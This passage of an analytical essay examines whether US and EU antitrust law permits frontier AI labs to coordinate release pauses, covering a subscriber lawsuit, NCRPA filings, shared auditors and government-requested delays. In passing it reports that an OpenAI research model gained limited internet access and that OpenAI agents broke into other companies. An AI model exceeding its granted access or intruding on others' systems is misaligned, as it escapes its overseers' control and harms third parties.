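An American waiver also wouldn't protect the labs in Europe, where they sell the same models. Constantin points out that since the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions, it has written only one informal safe harbor for standards among competitors, which covers sustainability. At the time, nobody had asked the Commission for one on AI.

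### What the subscribers must prove

On September 18, paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Huamani, the subscribers allege that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming people who pay for it.

The complaint relies on the executives' public statements. The suit is not frivolous, because rivals who publicly approve a public proposal within hours have done more than watch one another. But Amodei asked for legal permission before the labs coordinated, which is some evidence that he did not think they had already agreed to anything. The subscribers also have to explain what the companies agreed to do. "We need to pace the frontier" could describe a shared opinion, which courts do not treat as a conspiracy.

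Harm may be harder to prove than agreement. Customers seeking damages must show that they lost something, and the subscribers sued six days after the essay appeared. In that time they could hardly have gone without a model they would otherwise have had. An injunction against future coordination might be easier to win because it requires only a threatened loss.

The labs' later actions may have helped the plaintiffs. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models two days after the suit, and Anthropic announced a training delay in November. As far as anyone knows, both companies acted alone, but a lawyer could present each step as carrying out the September agreement. OpenAI can point to a specific security failure that prompted its pause. Anthropic would find it harder to show an independent reason, because Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. A lab that wants to slow down by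 itself now has good reason to record why, and to avoid mentioning its rivals.

No court had tested any of these claims when Huamani reported on the suit, three days after it began.

### The government's answer

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that, besides making public statements, the companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a moat is a barrier against competitors, so the administration was suggesting that the labs wanted to protect their market position.

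The charge that a pause would create a barrier to newcomers is only partly convincing if the pause is voluntary, because everyone outside the agreement would get a chance to catch up while the top four labs stopped releasing models. The charge fits better if the pause comes with rules that also bind newcomers, or if the leaders use it to agree to compete less in general.

On September 29 President Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, where six companies signed a voluntary accord on what he called "super intelligence." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the meeting, and reports that the White House was considering making the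 commitments binding.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the companies promised to wait for one another. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord did advance the part of Amodei's plan with the least legal risk. He wrote in November that the accord had recommended industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators, and that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

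In the same November essay, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. If Congress imposed such limits on every lab, the labs would not need a waiver to obey them. A law would also answer the objection that companies should not decide among themselves how fast to go. But Congress has not yet passed even the narrower Schiff–Banks bill, and rules that bind newcomers would invite the "moat-digging" charge again.

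### Pauses that labs made alone

Two of the labs slowed down on their own while the labs were asking for permission to slow down together. On August 18, after the July break-in, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. A second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company paused because a research model had gained limited internet access. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in alignment tests.

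On November 30 Anthropic said it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

OpenAI's shelved model and Anthropic's hold on releases are the closest things to a release pause in 2026, and neither company needed antitrust protection. In the first payoff example, a lab that waits while its rival releases gets the worst result. Labs that wait anyway must think that an early release would hurt them too, or that a short delay would do them little harm. Either belief should make a coordinated pause easier to arrange, because labs that will sometimes wait alone need less persuading to wait together.

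These pauses do not show that labs would hold back for long without an agreement. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about two weeks each, and both times it had a security problem to fix. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If much longer delays are necessary, labs would have to give up far more, so a promise from rivals to pause too would matter more.

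### Whether antitrust law is the real obstacle

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested for years that antitrust law discourages them from cooperating on security. According to a Just Security article, employees of leading developers have said in private meetings that their companies' lawyers are a central reason they do not cooperate more. The article's writers have a stake in the question, since they developed their own legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill.

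The best evidence about the labs comes from distillation. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to detect it, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it." He said that distillation had helped cut the American lead from between 12 and 18 months to between 4 and 6. Anthropic alone found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to Schiff's office. The labs lose money when others copy their models, so fear of antitrust law is a likelier explanation for their silence than a lack of interest in cooperating.

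Meserole represents the labs, though, and was speaking to people who could give them an exemption. Some of what the labs avoided discussing also looks fairly safe under existing law. The electric power companies got a favorable letter in 2000 for exchanging information about attacks, and a lab worried about discussing fake accounts could have asked for a similar one. Just Security objects that such letters often take months. That is a good reason not to use them in an emergency, but a weaker one when the problem has lasted most of a year.

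Critics think the labs have a more ordinary motive. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure encourages a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in that race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. A company in that position would benefit from an agreement that preserved its lead.

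This shows that Anthropic had something to gain from a pause, but not that its safety concerns were insincere. Musk and Altman also supported the idea, although OpenAI is losing to Anthropic in Karpf's account. A lab that is behind may also gain from a pause, by catching up. Since almost any lab could have a selfish reason to agree, motive is a poor test of whether labs mean what they say.

Three chief executives took a legal risk by endorsing a rival's slowdown on social media within a day. Lawyers who feared an antitrust suit would not have wanted this, which suggests that antitrust law deters engineers who need a lawyer's approval more than it deters the people in charge. The suit that followed shows that the risk was real. Fear of antitrust liability probably does hold back routine technical cooperation. It is less likely to be what prevents a long pause, since the labs had not publicly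 settled how long they would wait, for which models, or how anyone would check.

### What a filing would be worth

Suppose that several labs have decided to pause and are considering whether to notify the government under the NCRPA. Let *p* be the chance that they lose a damages suit, *D* the subscribers' actual loss, and *s* the chance that a court finds that the act covers the pause. Without a filing, their expected damages are 3*pD*. If they file and lose, they pay *D* when the court finds that the act covers the pause and 3*D* when it does not, so their expected damages are *p*[*sD* + 3(1 − *s*)*D*], or *pD*(3 − 2*s*). Filing therefore reduces their expected damages by 2*psD*.

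The table uses the $300 million loss from the earlier subscription example. The probabilities are guesses.

| | *p* | *s* | Expected damages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filing | 0.10 | | $90 million |
| Filing, and the act probably covers the pause | 0.10 | 0.8 | $42 million |
| Filing, and the act probably does not | 0.10 | 0.1 | $84 million |
| The same, but the filing helps the plaintiffs | 0.12 | 0.1 | $101 million |

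The lower value of *s* seems much more realistic for an explicit promise to wait, because Congress excluded agreements that restrict what a venture's members provide to customers. At that value, the filing saves only $6 million.

The last row matters because a filing detailed enough to have any chance of covering the pause would also help plaintiffs prove that an agreement existed. At *s* = 0.1, a filing increases expected damages if it raises *p* from 0.10 to just above 0.107. At *s* = 0.8, *p* could rise to 0.21 before expected damages increased. A filing might instead make a judge slightly more sympathetic, since companies rarely report their own cartels. If that lowered *p* to 0.09, expected damages at *s* = 0.1 would be $76 million. But courts give good motives little weight, so labs should not expect much credit for openness.

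Labs could also pause without a formal agreement. If a vague understanding based on public statements carried a 3 percent chance of losing in court, expected damages would be $27 million without any filing. A pause on those terms would be less reliable, but a lawyer who considered only liability would prefer it to any option in the table.

Filing also requires legal work and disclosing plans to two agencies. If these cost the labs $10 million, that would exceed the saving at *s* = 0.1 but would be only about a fifth of the $48 million saving at *s* = 0.8.

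Political exposure could cost more than the paperwork. The labs would be describing a slowdown to an administration that had already accused them of trying to shut out competitors and has shown that it can take models off the market. Just Security reports that export controls covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in 2026 because of concerns about their capabilities. In the subscription example, customers pay $1 billion a month, so losing all of that revenue for 18 days would cost about $600 million. If filing increased the chance of such a loss by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $6 million, the same as the saving. The government might also react well to a lab that kept it informed, particularly if the lab presented the delay as protection against China. Still, the saving is small enough that a cautious executive could reasonably decide not to file.

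The calculation leaves out criminal charges and injunctions, which a filing would not prevent, and it counts each dollar of possible loss equally, however large the total loss. A smaller lab might care more about its worst case, which falls from $900 million to $300 million if the act applies. That would make filing more attractive, but only if the lab thought a court was likely to apply the act.

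Joint testing has the opposite problem. The act probably covers it, so *s* might be 0.8, but customers would have little to sue over. With a 2 percent chance of losing and actual losses of $10 million, a filing would cut expected damages from $600,000 to $280,000. The $320,000 saved might just cover the legal work. So the act gives labs less protection for riskier conduct, which may explain why companies that know it well have not treated it as a solution. Another reason, according to Just Security, is that researchers who find an urgent problem often want to cooperate without a formal contract, which makes the NCRPA's notification process generally unavailable to them.

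If a lab has filed or asked for a review since September, the public might not know yet because of publication delays. According to Law360, the labs' known requests were for a broad exemption. We would expect this from the calculation, since an exemption is the only one of these protections that could remove most of the $90 million.

The Schiff–Banks bill would give labs a much stronger reason to notify. If *e* is the chance that a lab could prove its defense, notifying would reduce expected damages from 3*pD* to 3*pD*(1 − *e*). At even odds, they would fall from $90 million to $45 million. Even a one-in-fifteen chance would reduce them by as much as an NCRPA filing at *s* = 0.1, and the notice would be less likely to help plaintiffs because it would not be public. Labs that wanted a pause would probably notify, but labs that expected to gain more by releasing first would still have no reason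 to join the pause.

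## Testing pause agreements against each form of review

Current law gives little protection to labs that promise each other to delay releases, but labs could also slow down by making a weaker promise or none at all. Firmer promises are usually harder to defend in court, though a delay ordered by the government can be both firm and legally safe.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

The most developed proposal for a coordinated pause is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Felstead describes its five steps:

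1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers analyze the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

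Suppose lab A finds that its model gives amateurs usable help in making a pathogen. A stops work on it and notifies labs B and C, whose next models have similar abilities. B and C stop too, although neither of their models has failed a test. Much depends on who decides which models are similar, because B and C both have a reason to call their own models different.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, sign separate contracts with the same auditor, or obey a law that requires pausing. Felstead thinks voluntary pausing raises little antitrust concern, because nobody has agreed to anything. He sees a considerable risk in a contract among the labs, but thinks separate contracts with an auditor are easier to defend. Pausing because a law requires it would not violate antitrust law.

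The full scheme halts training and research as well as releases. The table below covers a narrower version that delays only releases, along with several other designs, starting with the least binding. Entries marked with an asterisk are inferences from the statute, court rulings and review letters. The others rest on the NCRPA's text, Felstead's analysis or the subscribers' pending lawsuit.

| Design | Have the labs agreed? | Per se risk | Does an NCRPA filing cover it? | Likely review letter | Private suits that remain |
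| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate public commitments | No, if each decides alone | None without an agreement | No, there is no venture to notify* | Unnecessary* | Claims that the statements amount to an agreement |
| Shared tests and incident notices | Yes, but not on releases | Low | Probably | Favorable* | Suits for actual damages |
| Common standard with outside certification | Yes, on the standard | Low, unless labs promise to sell only certified models* | The standards body, but not the labs | Favorable if the standard is voluntary* | Suits by customers and by developers that fail* |
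| Separate contracts with one auditor | Probably* | Serious, but labs have an argument for the rule of reason | The testing, but probably not the pause* | No stated position* | Treble damages for the pause* |
| Mutual promise to pause after any failure | Yes | High | Probably not | No stated position, or a refusal* | Treble damages* |
| Fixed moratorium | Yes | Very high* | No* | A refusal* | Treble damages* |
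| Delay at the government's request | No, if each lab answers separately* | Low* | Unnecessary* | Favorable* | Claims that the labs also agreed among themselves* |
| Delay that a law or order requires | No | None | Unnecessary* | Unnecessary* | None for obeying a valid order* |

### Commitments that each lab makes alone

A lab can reduce its legal risk by making its commitment depend only on its own model, as in "We will hold any model that fails this test." Unlike "We will wait if you will," this is not an offer to rivals, but it also gives the lab no assurance about what rivals will do.

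A promise in OpenAI's charter falls somewhere between these two. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, the company says it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead thinks the decision to stop competing might, on its own, count as unilateral. But the other project would presumably have to accept OpenAI's help, and the charter anticipates case-by-case agreements. Once the two companies had settled terms, a court might find that they had unlawfully agreed to restrict output. The clause has no measurable trigger, though, so OpenAI may never have to act on it.

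The subscribers' lawsuit shows that a lab has little control over how others read its statements. According to Huamani, the complaint dates the coordination to a July 2026 statement, signed by senior employees of several labs, about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That statement asked the government to support a global effort, which is ordinarily lawful. Stan adds that the complaint cites Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver. OpenAI could argue that he was promising to act alone, while the plaintiffs could argue that he was promising to coordinate without permission.

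### Shared tests and common standards

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This seems right for joint testing, as long as each lab stays free to release its models. The NCRPA probably covers the research, and the electric power companies' letter from 2000 is a good precedent for exchanging information about weaknesses.

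Tests of unreleased models can reveal their makers' business plans. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided most of this problem in their 2025 pilot by testing models that were already public, but such tests come too late to delay a release. Outside testers could instead examine unreleased models and notify the other labs of any fault and a possible fix, without disclosing how capable the model is or when its maker plans to sell it.

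A notice of this kind could slow releases without making anyone wait, if labs find the same fault in their own models and decide to repair it. Testers could also publish every failure, so a lab that released a failed model would have to explain that decision to its customers.

A common standard would give those customers something simpler to look for. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, Hovenkamp (2026) discusses private standard setting for AI and sees an apparent need for more regulatory limits. He says former FTC chair Lina Khan believes that courts, the FTC and existing law can deal with dangerous AI products after their release. He replies that if that approach worked well enough, it would be hard to see why so many organizations set standards in advance for things like building materials and electrical products.

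The standard works as a pause only if something stops labs from selling models that fail it. Hospitals, insurers or government buyers could do this by insisting on certified models, and the labs would then need no agreement with one another. If the labs instead agree among themselves to sell only certified models, their agreement is an output restriction, even though it includes a test.

Labs that control a standard could also use it against a competitor. In 1980 steel companies packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted to keep plastic electrical conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the companies were not immune from an antitrust suit, even though governments often adopt the code. A developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download, could bring a similar suit if closed labs wrote a standard requiring safeguards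 that only a closed lab can maintain. Open-weight developers would therefore need a real vote on the standard, but they might use that vote to weaken the test.

### One auditor for several labs

Under Alaga and Schuett's auditor version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor. The lab promises to pause some of its work if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed.

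A lab's promise to hold back its own model if it fails carries much less legal risk than a promise to stop when another lab's model fails. The first is close to a unilateral safety policy with outside verification. Felstead calls the second a cross-commitment, because one firm's result restricts another firm's output. The labs could still argue that the rule of reason should apply to it, because an independent auditor would leave them little discretion to use the pause for commercial ends.

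Labs would gain little legal protection by signing separate contracts instead of one joint agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a theater chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked each to require a minimum ticket price at theaters that showed its films after their first run. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy, even without proof that the distributors had spoken to one another, because each had joined the plan knowing that it required the others' cooperation. AI labs that sign identical contracts with one auditor, each knowing that the others have signed, would be in a similar position.

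The auditor could keep its client list secret. That would weaken the evidence of an agreement, but each lab would know less about whether its rivals were bound, and the main reason to use a common auditor is to know this.

### Promises to pause together

If the labs promise one another directly to pause, they clearly have an agreement, and the NCRPA would probably not cover it. A test-based trigger still helps them somewhat, because they can identify the danger, explain why similar models might share it, and show that most releases go ahead.

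Mutual triggers also create bad incentives. A lab that is about to fall behind could submit a model it expects to fail, which would stop its stronger rivals during the investigation. Labs that are ahead would prefer tests that nobody fails. An outside evaluator could reduce both problems by choosing the tests and checking whether a submitted model is really meant for release.

A fixed moratorium, such as an agreement that nobody will release a new frontier model for six months, avoids these disputes. Anyone can see whether a lab has complied, which makes it the easiest pause to verify, and it also delays models whose dangers no existing test would find. But it would be the hardest to defend, because it delays safe models too and the labs could not point to a test result that justified the date. A court would probably ask why they had not tested each model and released those that passed.

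### Delays that the government requests or orders

In 2026 the federal government twice kept frontier models from most of their customers. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that on June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news." On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

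OpenAI held a finished model back from most customers for about 12 days, and the public record shows no agreement with a rival to do so. If an agency separately asked four labs to wait for the same tests, customers would face much the same delay as in a coordinated pause. Each lab would also have some reason to believe the others were waiting, because the agency had presumably asked them too.

The labs could still risk antitrust liability by arranging the details among themselves, or by agreeing to comply only if everyone did. Informal encouragement from officials is not a defense. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a joint scheme to raise gasoline prices, even if government employees had known of it and tacitly approved.

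A lab that waited at the government's request might also find it hard to show that it had no choice. President Trump's June 2 executive order directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework for frontier models, but it said the section on that framework did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it. On September 9, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. The secrecy also creates a legal problem for labs, because the pandemic review letters accepted conduct that followed a clearly defined federal policy under an agency's supervision. A lab can hardly prove that it followed such a policy if nobody outside the government can read it.

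The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. It objects that the president took control of releases without explicit authority from Congress and could use that control to reward friends. For example, he could secretly delay one company's model while approving a competitor's, which would harm competition more than a pause that treated every lab alike. The argument identifies a real drawback of relying on requests, though it relies heavily on what happened to two companies in one month, and the framework's actual terms might be milder. An antitrust lawyer might prefer requests to an agreement, but a lab would have to trust officials to treat its rivals the same way.

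The center accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model. It wants Congress to authorize temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Such a law would give labs a firmer basis for waiting than a secret framework does. It would also give the decision to an administration that has been unsympathetic to the labs' own requests to slow down.

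### Drafting an agreement with the best chance

Suppose four labs begin with this draft:

1. No member will release a model more capable than its current best until every member agrees that the new model is safe.
2. Members will tell one another their planned release dates and test results.
3. A member that releases early will lose access to the joint tests.

This pause would probably be effective, but it would do very badly in court. Each lab would have a veto over its rivals' products, as the carmakers did in the smog case. The labs could make six changes to improve their chances, but each would weaken the pause.

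The labs could agree to a narrow trigger, holding back models only after a model fails a published test for substantial help with biological weapons. Most releases would then go ahead on time, and the labs could name the danger they were trying to prevent. But the agreement would no longer cover other dangers. It would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July, or address Amodei's concern about AI systems building their successors. A model might also pass because the test was poor.

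An independent evaluator could run the test and decide which other models are similar enough that their release should also pause, so rivals would no longer judge one another's products. But the labs would have to trust the evaluator with their most valuable models, and one mistake could stop all their releases. An evaluator that depends on the labs' fees might also hesitate to fail any of their models. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, so access may be less of a problem for some labs.

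**An expiry date** could end each hold after 45 days and the whole agreement after a year. In the earlier subscription example, a three-month pause cost customers $300 million, so a 45-day hold would cost them about $150 million. The disadvantage is that a lab can wait for the hold to expire instead of fixing the model. If the repair takes 90 days, the lab can release the model after 45 with the fault still in it.

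**No exchange of prices or release plans.** The labs could give their models to the evaluator in confidence and learn only whether a hold was in force. This matches the assurances that the electric power and drug companies gave in their review requests. But if a rival released nothing, a lab could not tell whether the rival was holding a finished model or didn't have one. In the trust version of the payoff example, that uncertainty could be enough to make the lab release its own model.

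After these four changes, the labs could reasonably argue that the rule of reason should apply. But the agreement would still keep one lab's product off the market because of another lab's failure, so the labs would probably still face treble damages.

**Each lab holds only its own failed model.** This fifth change removes the cross-commitment. Suppose each of the four labs submits one model, and each model independently has a 10 percent chance of failing. If one failure stops everyone, all four labs wait 34 percent of the time, and each round of tests holds back about 1.4 models on average. If each lab holds only its own failures, the average is 0.4. The change would therefore end the delay of, on average, about one model per round that passed its own test.

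If only the lab whose model fails the test has to pause, the loss in safety depends on how good the test is. A good test would already have caught the dangerous models, so delaying the others would add little. But if similar models share dangers that the test often misses, the original agreement would have delayed dangerous models that this one lets through. The failing lab would also have to wait while its rivals kept selling, which gives it a stronger reason to dispute the result or leave the agreement.

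**Each lab keeps the final decision.** A promise to hold one's own failed model still restricts what a member provides to customers, so paragraph 2 of the NCRPA's exclusions would probably apply. To avoid this, the labs could make the hold a recommendation. The final agreement would look roughly like this:

1. Each member gives its frontier models to an independent evaluator once training ends.
2. The evaluator runs published tests for help with biological weapons and makes every failure public.
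3. The evaluator recommends that the developer of a failed model hold it for up to 45 days while repairing it.
4. A member may release any model at any time, but if the model has failed, the member publishes its reasons on the day of release.
5. The evaluator passes on technical details of faults and fixes, but nothing about prices, costs, release dates or product plans.
6. Any developer may join on the same terms, and the agreement ends after one year.

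An NCRPA filing would probably cover this agreement, and the Justice Department would probably issue a favorable letter. Subscribers could still sue, but they would have trouble identifying any product that the agreement had kept from them.

The agreement no longer contains a promise to pause, although it could still cause pauses. In the first payoff example, a lab would wait even if its rivals imposed no penalty, as long as releasing a model that had publicly failed reduced its payoff by more than one point through lost customers. This incentive works best for dangers that customers care about. A bank might refuse to use a model that leaks its data, but it has less reason to avoid one that helps a stranger make a weapon.

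Labs that want more than publicity could keep the binding 45-day hold on their own failed models and accept the loss of NCRPA protection for that clause. This seems to be their best compromise under current law. The Justice Department might decline to take a position on it, but the labs could at least argue that each was delaying only a model it had independent grounds to delay.

### What a purpose-built notification law would need

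Felstead has suggested amending the NCRPA to cover output restrictions that are demonstrably linked to reducing risk. The labs would have to agree on them through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process, with narrowly defined triggers such as a newly discovered vulnerability. He also sees merit in a draft law by the Law Reform Institute, which would exempt exchanges of information and assistance about frontier risks but let the Justice Department and the FTC seek injunctions against anticompetitive conduct. That draft would help with incident notices, but it does not clearly cover an agreement to pause a release.

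The NCRPA's gaps, and the problems that other industries had with their protections, suggest what a law for pauses would need:

- **Express coverage of release delays.** Labs should not have to persuade a court that a delay is really research.
- **Protection from private and state suits.** Limiting damages is not enough if a judge can order the labs to stop pausing. Federal agencies could keep the power to seek an injunction.
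- **Protection from the day of filing.** In an emergency, labs might need to act first and file within two or three days.
- **A trigger that an outsider can confirm.** A failed test is easier to prove than good motives. An evaluator's written finding could create a presumption that the delay qualifies.
- **A maximum length.** Notification might be enough for the first 60 or 90 days, with government approval necessary for anything longer.
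- **A short public notice and a confidential file.** Customers should learn that a pause exists, what risk it addresses and when it ends. The law should bar plaintiffs from using the filing to prove an agreement, or labs may prefer to say nothing.
- **Separate judgments for each lab.** One participant's bad faith should not remove the others' protection, as the universities' critics argued that it did under the financial-aid exemption.
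- **Technical reviewers.** Antitrust lawyers cannot easily judge a dangerous-capability test, so they would need help from an agency that can.

The Schiff–Banks bill meets several of these conditions, but it sets no time limit and requires labs to prove their motives. If the bill had an outside trigger and a firm time limit, Congress could relax the proof requirement without protecting every delay that a lab calls a safety measure.

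These conditions partly conflict. The more a law does to prevent abuse, the more it resembles advance approval, which is slow and gives officials control over the pause. A reasonable middle course would let labs start a pause as soon as they notify officials, but require approval to continue it past 60 days.

### Objections to such a law

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on development limits. But the two requests are compatible, because a company that wants a law to slow everyone down might sensibly ask for permission to coordinate until Congress passes it. Ferguson might also accept new guidance even if he opposed an exemption, since he voted against withdrawing the agencies' collaboration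 guidelines in 2024.

A stronger objection, made by Karpf and others, is that labs should not police themselves. A notification law lets companies decide when to restrict their own products, and the public learns about it afterwards. An independent trigger reduces this problem, but the labs would still choose the evaluator unless the law did. One respondent in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey concluded that government should instead regulate frontier AI in advance. Regulation would also bind labs that refuse to join a voluntary pause, which no safe harbor can do. But Congress would have to agree on what to require of labs, whereas a notification law would only need agreement on what to permit.

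Other respondents worried about what Congress would write. One thought a statute might lock in rules that technology would soon make obsolete, and another expected a one-size-fits-all exemption to be incoherent. A sunset date would help with obsolescence, but only if pauses that began before the date stayed protected afterwards. The cybersecurity law's lapses show the risk of letting protection expire.

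The same survey raised the concern that if safety can justify less competition in AI, other industries will ask for similar treatment for their own social goals. This is a good reason to keep courts from weighing safety against competition case by case, but it applies less to a statute, which Congress can limit to one industry and a few named risks. Congress has already written narrow exemptions for television violence and financial aid without opening antitrust law to every social goal. One respondent thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance to avoid a slippery slope.

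New guidance might be the easiest of Felstead's proposals to achieve. In his comment for Mercatus, a free-market research center, Abbott suggested safe harbors or explicit presumptions of legality for standards and safety testing. But copying the old guidelines would help little with a pause, because their safety zone for research required at least three other independent research efforts. If there are five frontier labs, the zone could cover two working together but not a pause among four.

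### Limits outside the United States

An NCRPA filing does not bind the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for an unlawful agreement. European law applies to agreements that companies carry out in Europe, even if they signed them in California. Labs that delayed a model worldwide would also withhold it from European customers.

Felstead mentions the Commission's block exemptions, which cover whole categories of agreements, as a possible model for AI safety work. The current exemption for joint research would probably not protect a pause. Competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25 percent, and a clause that limits output or sales can remove the exemption from the whole agreement. Labs would therefore be wise to keep a joint testing agreement separate from any promise to pause, though European officials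 could still treat the two as one arrangement. Felstead also suggests exploring the class exemptions that Australia's competition authority can issue.

Public law may be a more useful route in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to every developer that sells such a model in the EU, so they set a common minimum without any agreement among the labs. However, they do not require a developer to wait for its rivals.

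A filing with American regulators also places no duty on a foreign lab. Felstead recounts that Anthropic's institute thought a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI could in principle join an American research venture and share its protection in American courts. But it could still release a model from China at any time, and export controls might prevent American labs from sharing their unreleased models with it.

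Amodei wants the United States to pursue safety coordination with China while keeping export controls in place, and he welcomed the White House's steps toward an incident hotline between the two governments. A hotline could spread warnings about a dangerous fault, much as incident notices would among American labs, but it would not commit either country's labs to hold back a model.
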